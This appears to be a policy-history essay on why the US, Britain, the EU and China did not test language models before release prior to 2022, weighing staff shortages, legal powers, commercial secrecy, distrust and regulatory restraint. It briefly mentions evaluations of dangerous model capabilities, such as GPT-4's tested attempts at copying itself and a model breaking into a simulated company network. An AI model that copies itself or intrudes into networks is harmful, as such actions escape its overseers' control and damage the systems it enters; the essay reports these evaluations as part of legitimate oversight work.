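An agency without technical staff doesn't know what to ask a developer for and could do little with a model if it got one. In March 2021, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and Work of the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), called the shortage of such staff the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* attributed the shortage to low pay, slow hiring and slow security clearances. The commission thought the biggest obstacle was technologists' belief, too often correct, that they could not do meaningful work in government with modern tools.

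Companies also had far more money. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. The share of people with new AI doctorates who went into industry rose from about 20% to about 70% in the two decades to 2023.

The shortage was just as bad in Britain, although DeepMind is based in London. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) states that when Ian Hogarth arrived as chair that June, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had joined in April.

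Eleven weeks later the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience, and Hogarth's *Second progress report* soon put the figure at 150. Combined totals make a team sound more experienced than it is, since ten people with five years each have 50. Still, a government that could hire a team in one summer could probably have hired a smaller one in 2019 if a minister had wanted it. The researchers came once the government had interesting work for them, which fits the NSCAI's diagnosis. The taskforce also brought in outside groups, including the team that had tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center, though few such groups existed before 2022.

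### No mandate or legal power

Before 2022, no American or European law required developers to show anyone an unreleased language model, and no agency was responsible for requesting access. China required security assessments for some online services, but those rules did not cover models that stayed in the laboratory. Officials who asked for a model anyway could not have explained why their office should have access to a company's most valuable property. In 2021, even Whittlestone and Clark, who wanted governments to monitor AI closely, ruled out privileged access to company systems.

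Throughout the years before 2022, the United States had more legal power to demand information from AI developers than it used. President Biden's reporting requirement of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Commerce Department had used for decades to make companies answer surveys about industries important to defence. Republicans and the AI industry considered Biden's use of the act an overreach, Axios reports. An earlier president might have faced the same objection.

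A government doesn't need legal power to ask developers to cooperate. NIST tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems that developers had submitted voluntarily, and the later agreements to test language models were also voluntary. The lack of a responsible office mattered more than the lack of legal power. A developer that wanted to warn the government about a model in 2020 would have had to work out whether to call NIST, the Pentagon or a member of Congress.

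### Speed, openness and secrecy

Developers had commercial reasons not to show officials their unreleased models. A government test might delay a launch, and any outsider who saw a model could leak its existence to a rival. The academic habit of publishing work as soon as it was finished also left little to show officials in private.

OpenAI found out how strong those habits were when it held back GPT-2. Clark describes the decision as extremely unpopular. Some critics saw it as strange marketing, and others as a betrayal of academic norms and of the word "open" in the company's name. Clark suspects the slow release encouraged other groups to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong.

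Commercial pressure grew as research moved into companies. According to Just Security, universities produced most of the important machine-learning models of 2014, but by 2022 industry produced all but three of the dozens that Stanford's AI Index tracked. OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing and staff. DeepMind had Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, by about the end of 2020 but did not describe it publicly until December 2021.

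AI researchers were less attached to openness than the anger over GPT-2 suggests. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported other answers from the late-2019 survey, these from 524 researchers. While 84% said that researchers must always share a broad description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most (59%) agreed that institutions should discuss the possible harms of their work before publishing it. Only 17% of those invited took part, and most respondents did not set launch dates, so the survey is better evidence of academic norms than of company strategy.

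OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 is the best evidence that commercial incentives did not rule out government testing. OpenAI let dozens of outside experts test the model in the months before its release. Adding a few government testers would have slightly increased the risk of a leak but need not have delayed the launch.

### Distrust

Many AI researchers did not want to help the armed forces, and engineers will not want to hand over a model if they suspect that a test is the first step towards a weapon. In the same survey, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to manage AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 for the American public. Of all the researchers, 59% supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven and only 9% opposed it, while 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on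 lethal autonomous weapons.

But this distrust was fairly specific. Only 6% strongly opposed other researchers working on military logistics, compared with 58% for lethal autonomous weapons. The EU scored 1.98 for trust, and scientific organisations scored above 2. OpenAI's staff might have revolted over an invitation from the Pentagon to test GPT-3, but probably not over one from a civilian body such as NIST. The NSCAI's mix of technology executives and former defence officials also suggests that senior people in the two fields were on good terms.

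Distrust of developers can also lead a government to test their models. The Frontier AI Taskforce justified its work in 2023 by warning that companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Before 2022, officials may not have been interested enough in language models to distrust what companies said about them.

### Official restraint and narrow uses

The clearest statement of US policy was *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), which Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued on 17 November 2020. He told federal agencies that, for AI made and used outside government, they should avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. He wrote that making no new rules might sometimes be the best course. Agencies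 also had to compare an AI system's risks with those of whatever it would replace.

The guidance covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn specialised tasks. Read literally, it told agencies nothing about models like GPT-3, which was not specialised and had already been available to selected users for five months. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called the document reasoned and its scope reasonable, but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation.

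Other people were also thinking about narrow uses. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers which problems companies and governments most needed to manage in the next ten years, the top answers included bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars and mass surveillance. Whittlestone and Clark gave face recognition, deepfakes and video recommendations as examples of technologies that had caught governments off guard. These problems were already affecting people, so it made sense for officials to start with them. But a test for bias in face recognition doesn't show whether a language model can write malicious code.

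The security establishment was more ambitious, but it aimed to develop AI faster. Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's version of Collingridge's dilemma, that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and concluded that the United States had to speed up its AI work at once or risk losing to China. They foresaw AI-powered cyberattacks and proposed responding by giving American agencies better AI.

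None of this stopped an agency from cooperating with a developer. Vought encouraged pilot programmes, voluntary frameworks written with industry, and safe harbours, and he allowed agencies to use those programmes to collect data on how companies designed and developed AI. He also told agencies to consider national security. An official who wanted to test GPT-3 with OpenAI's consent could have cited several paragraphs in support.

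Agencies also may not have followed the policy closely. By late 2022, about 88% of the agencies that probably had to submit a plan for regulating AI had not done so. Biden took office two months after the guidance appeared, and his administration also did not arrange tests of language models in its first two years. In October 2022, two months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the administration published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" that called for testing before deployment, but most of its examples concerned systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan.

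### What had changed by late 2023

By the end of 2023, Britain had founded its testing institute, the United States was setting one up, and leading developers had agreed in principle to let governments test their models. An obstacle that had not eased by then cannot by itself explain the earlier lack of collaboration.

| Possible obstacle | Situation in late 2023 | Had it changed? |
|---|---|---|
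| Low expectations | Researchers' date for human-level AI had moved from 2060 to 2047 | Yes |
| Too few technical staff | Britain had a growing team; the US institute was only starting | Yes in Britain, barely in the US |
| No legal power | Some US reporting duties under a 1950 law, but no right to test a model | Hardly |
| Commercial incentives | More competition and more secrecy than in 2020 | They had grown stronger |
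| Distrust | Companies had promised access, but nobody had repeated the 2019 survey | Unclear |
| Official restraint | Biden had ordered reports; Britain still preferred to avoid new laws | In part |

Governments' lack of legal power and companies' commercial incentives were therefore probably not the main reason there was so little collaboration before 2022. Britain had no more legal power over OpenAI in 2023 than in 2020, and OpenAI had much more to lose from a delay. Both factors may still have contributed, and they affected the form collaboration took. It was voluntary because governments could not compel it, and companies kept control of their launch dates.

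Staff shortages also look more like a result of the lack of collaboration than a cause of it. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain access to their models, his government had hardly anyone who could have tested them. It recruited those staff after the companies had promised access.

The first change was a growing sense that powerful AI was close. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, call the release of ChatGPT a watershed that turned AI from an interest of a few governments into a preoccupation of many. Grace and colleagues measured a similar shift among researchers, whose forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in a single year. But the researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of only one year. They may have changed their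 minds about the general direction of AI more than about any particular ability.

The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations than for choosing between the rest. ChatGPT persuaded experts, but it also gave voters something to worry about and politicians a reason to be seen acting. Developers could now expect regulation, which gave them a reason to cooperate. A single case isn't enough to separate these simultaneous effects. Still, low expectations fit the order of events better than any other explanation, as long as "expectations" includes those of ministers and the public.

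### Four governments without early access

The United States, Britain, the EU and China had very different laws and politics, yet all four seem to have lacked early access to general-purpose models. American politics, including Vought's guidance and the dispute over Project Maven, therefore does not easily explain the apparent lack of access in the other three.

Just Security suggests that most states feared overregulation more than underregulation, because strict rules might drive companies abroad. It names the EU and China as the main exceptions. The EU was drafting the world's most ambitious AI law, and between 2020 and 2023 China imposed changes on its technology companies that cut their value by trillions of dollars. But neither had early access to unreleased models, so willingness to regulate evidently did not lead officials to ask for it.

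In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) offers an explanation that could apply everywhere. The US government could see where the early internet was going because the Defense Department funded it, federal agencies set its technical rules, and universities built it. Private laboratories built large language models with their own money and for their own purposes, so governments lost sight of what was coming, and even the laboratories did not fully know.

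This explains why officials had to ask for information that an earlier generation would have received automatically, but not why they failed to ask. There is no sign that security agencies tested even publicly funded models such as BLOOM. Kim's own example of genetically modified crops also shows that governments can regulate a technology without owning it. In the 1990s, governments decided what safety evidence a biotechnology company had to provide before its crops could enter the food supply, without trying to match the companies' research.

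The four governments may have lacked access for partly different reasons. Most leading developers were American, so the EU would have had to ask foreign companies for voluntary access. Chinese regulators cared most about what the public would read, so unreleased models interested them less. China also publishes little about its security agencies, so a test there could have taken place without any public record.

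Britain's lack of collaboration is the hardest to explain, because a leading developer, DeepMind, was based in its capital and there was no language barrier with the others. In its September 2021 national AI strategy, the government said it took the long-term risk of uncontrolled general AI seriously. DeepMind had already had its language model Gopher for months, but officials don't seem to have connected their concern to it. The most plausible explanation common to all four governments is that they thought of language models as research or ordinary software, and saw no reason to examine one before its release.

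### The case that little was lost

The lack of collaboration may not have mattered much, because language models before 2022 were weak by later standards. GPT-2 could produce fluent fake news but little else of use to a criminal, and even GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself when outside experts tested it. A government tester in 2019 might have spent months confirming that a model posed little danger.

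Clark, who helped plan the cautious release of GPT-2, makes the best-informed version of this argument. Five years later, he wrote that all the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 had happened, but mostly with much better models and less severely than the company had expected. He wrote that the most disruptive use so far had been mass-producing low-quality content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He thinks OpenAI went wrong partly by imagining attackers as skilled as itself, when in practice misuse spread once somebody had made the tools easy enough for anyone to use.

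Controls on GPT-2 would also soon have become hopeless to enforce. Clark estimates that training such a model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. He adds that governments seldom give up powers, so a mistaken rule from 2019 might still be in force.

The EU's experience supports him. The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no clear place for general-purpose models. If it had passed quickly in that form, Europe would have had a detailed law that largely failed to cover the technology that dominated the AI debate by 2023.

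As a co-founder of Anthropic, Clark had an interest in light regulation, although he was also criticising his own earlier judgment. He was writing in June 2024, almost two years before Mythos Preview could break into a simulated company network. His argument is convincing about early rules but much less so about early preparation. He doesn't apply it to preparation himself, and he remained confident that governments should track what AI models can do, because that would be useful however the technology developed.

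### What governments could have built anyway

A government could have made some useful preparations without guessing which danger would come first. The most obvious was hiring a small technical team. The Institute for Progress puts the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so ten people would have cost the US government about $3.5 million a year, less than a quarter of 1% of what it spent on academic AI research outside defence in 2021. The team could have learned on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were safe enough to make mistakes with.

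Whittlestone and Clark proposed starting with small pilot projects of this sort. They expected the staff to be useful in unplanned ways, such as advising other agencies and building better technical relationships with companies. They also thought security monitoring might involve companies and governments privately sharing information about emerging threats. A team with these relationships would have been an obvious one for OpenAI to contact when it finished training GPT-4.

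Congress could also have passed legal protections early, guaranteeing that what a developer told the team in confidence would stay out of public records and could not be passed to competitors. It could have copied the protections it gave in 2015 to companies that shared information about cyber threats. None of this required a definition of a dangerous AI model, which Congress would probably have written badly in 2019.

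Governments would have gained mostly time and practice from preparing earlier. A government team that was ready in 2021 could have asked OpenAI for access to GPT-4 in August 2022, one and a half to two years before Britain's first tests and the first American agreements. OpenAI might have refused, though it did let Icelandic volunteers work on the model before its release.

Two more years would perhaps have made less difference by 2026 than it seems. Britain hired a capable team within a few months of deciding to, which suggests that waiting did little to hurt its recruitment. The British and American institutes had been testing models for about two years when the dispute over Fable 5 began, and there was still no agreed way to measure how severe a gap in a model's safeguards was. An earlier start would have made an agreed measure more likely, but by no means certain. A team that spent 2019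 to 2022 reporting that language models were not very dangerous might also have lost its funding just before the models became interesting to study.

The arrangements the United States made in 2023 and 2024 give some idea of which early efforts would have lasted. Trump scrapped the reporting requirement in Biden's order, although Axios points out that it covered the kind of weakness that later led to the export controls on Anthropic. The testing institute and its voluntary agreements survived the change of president.
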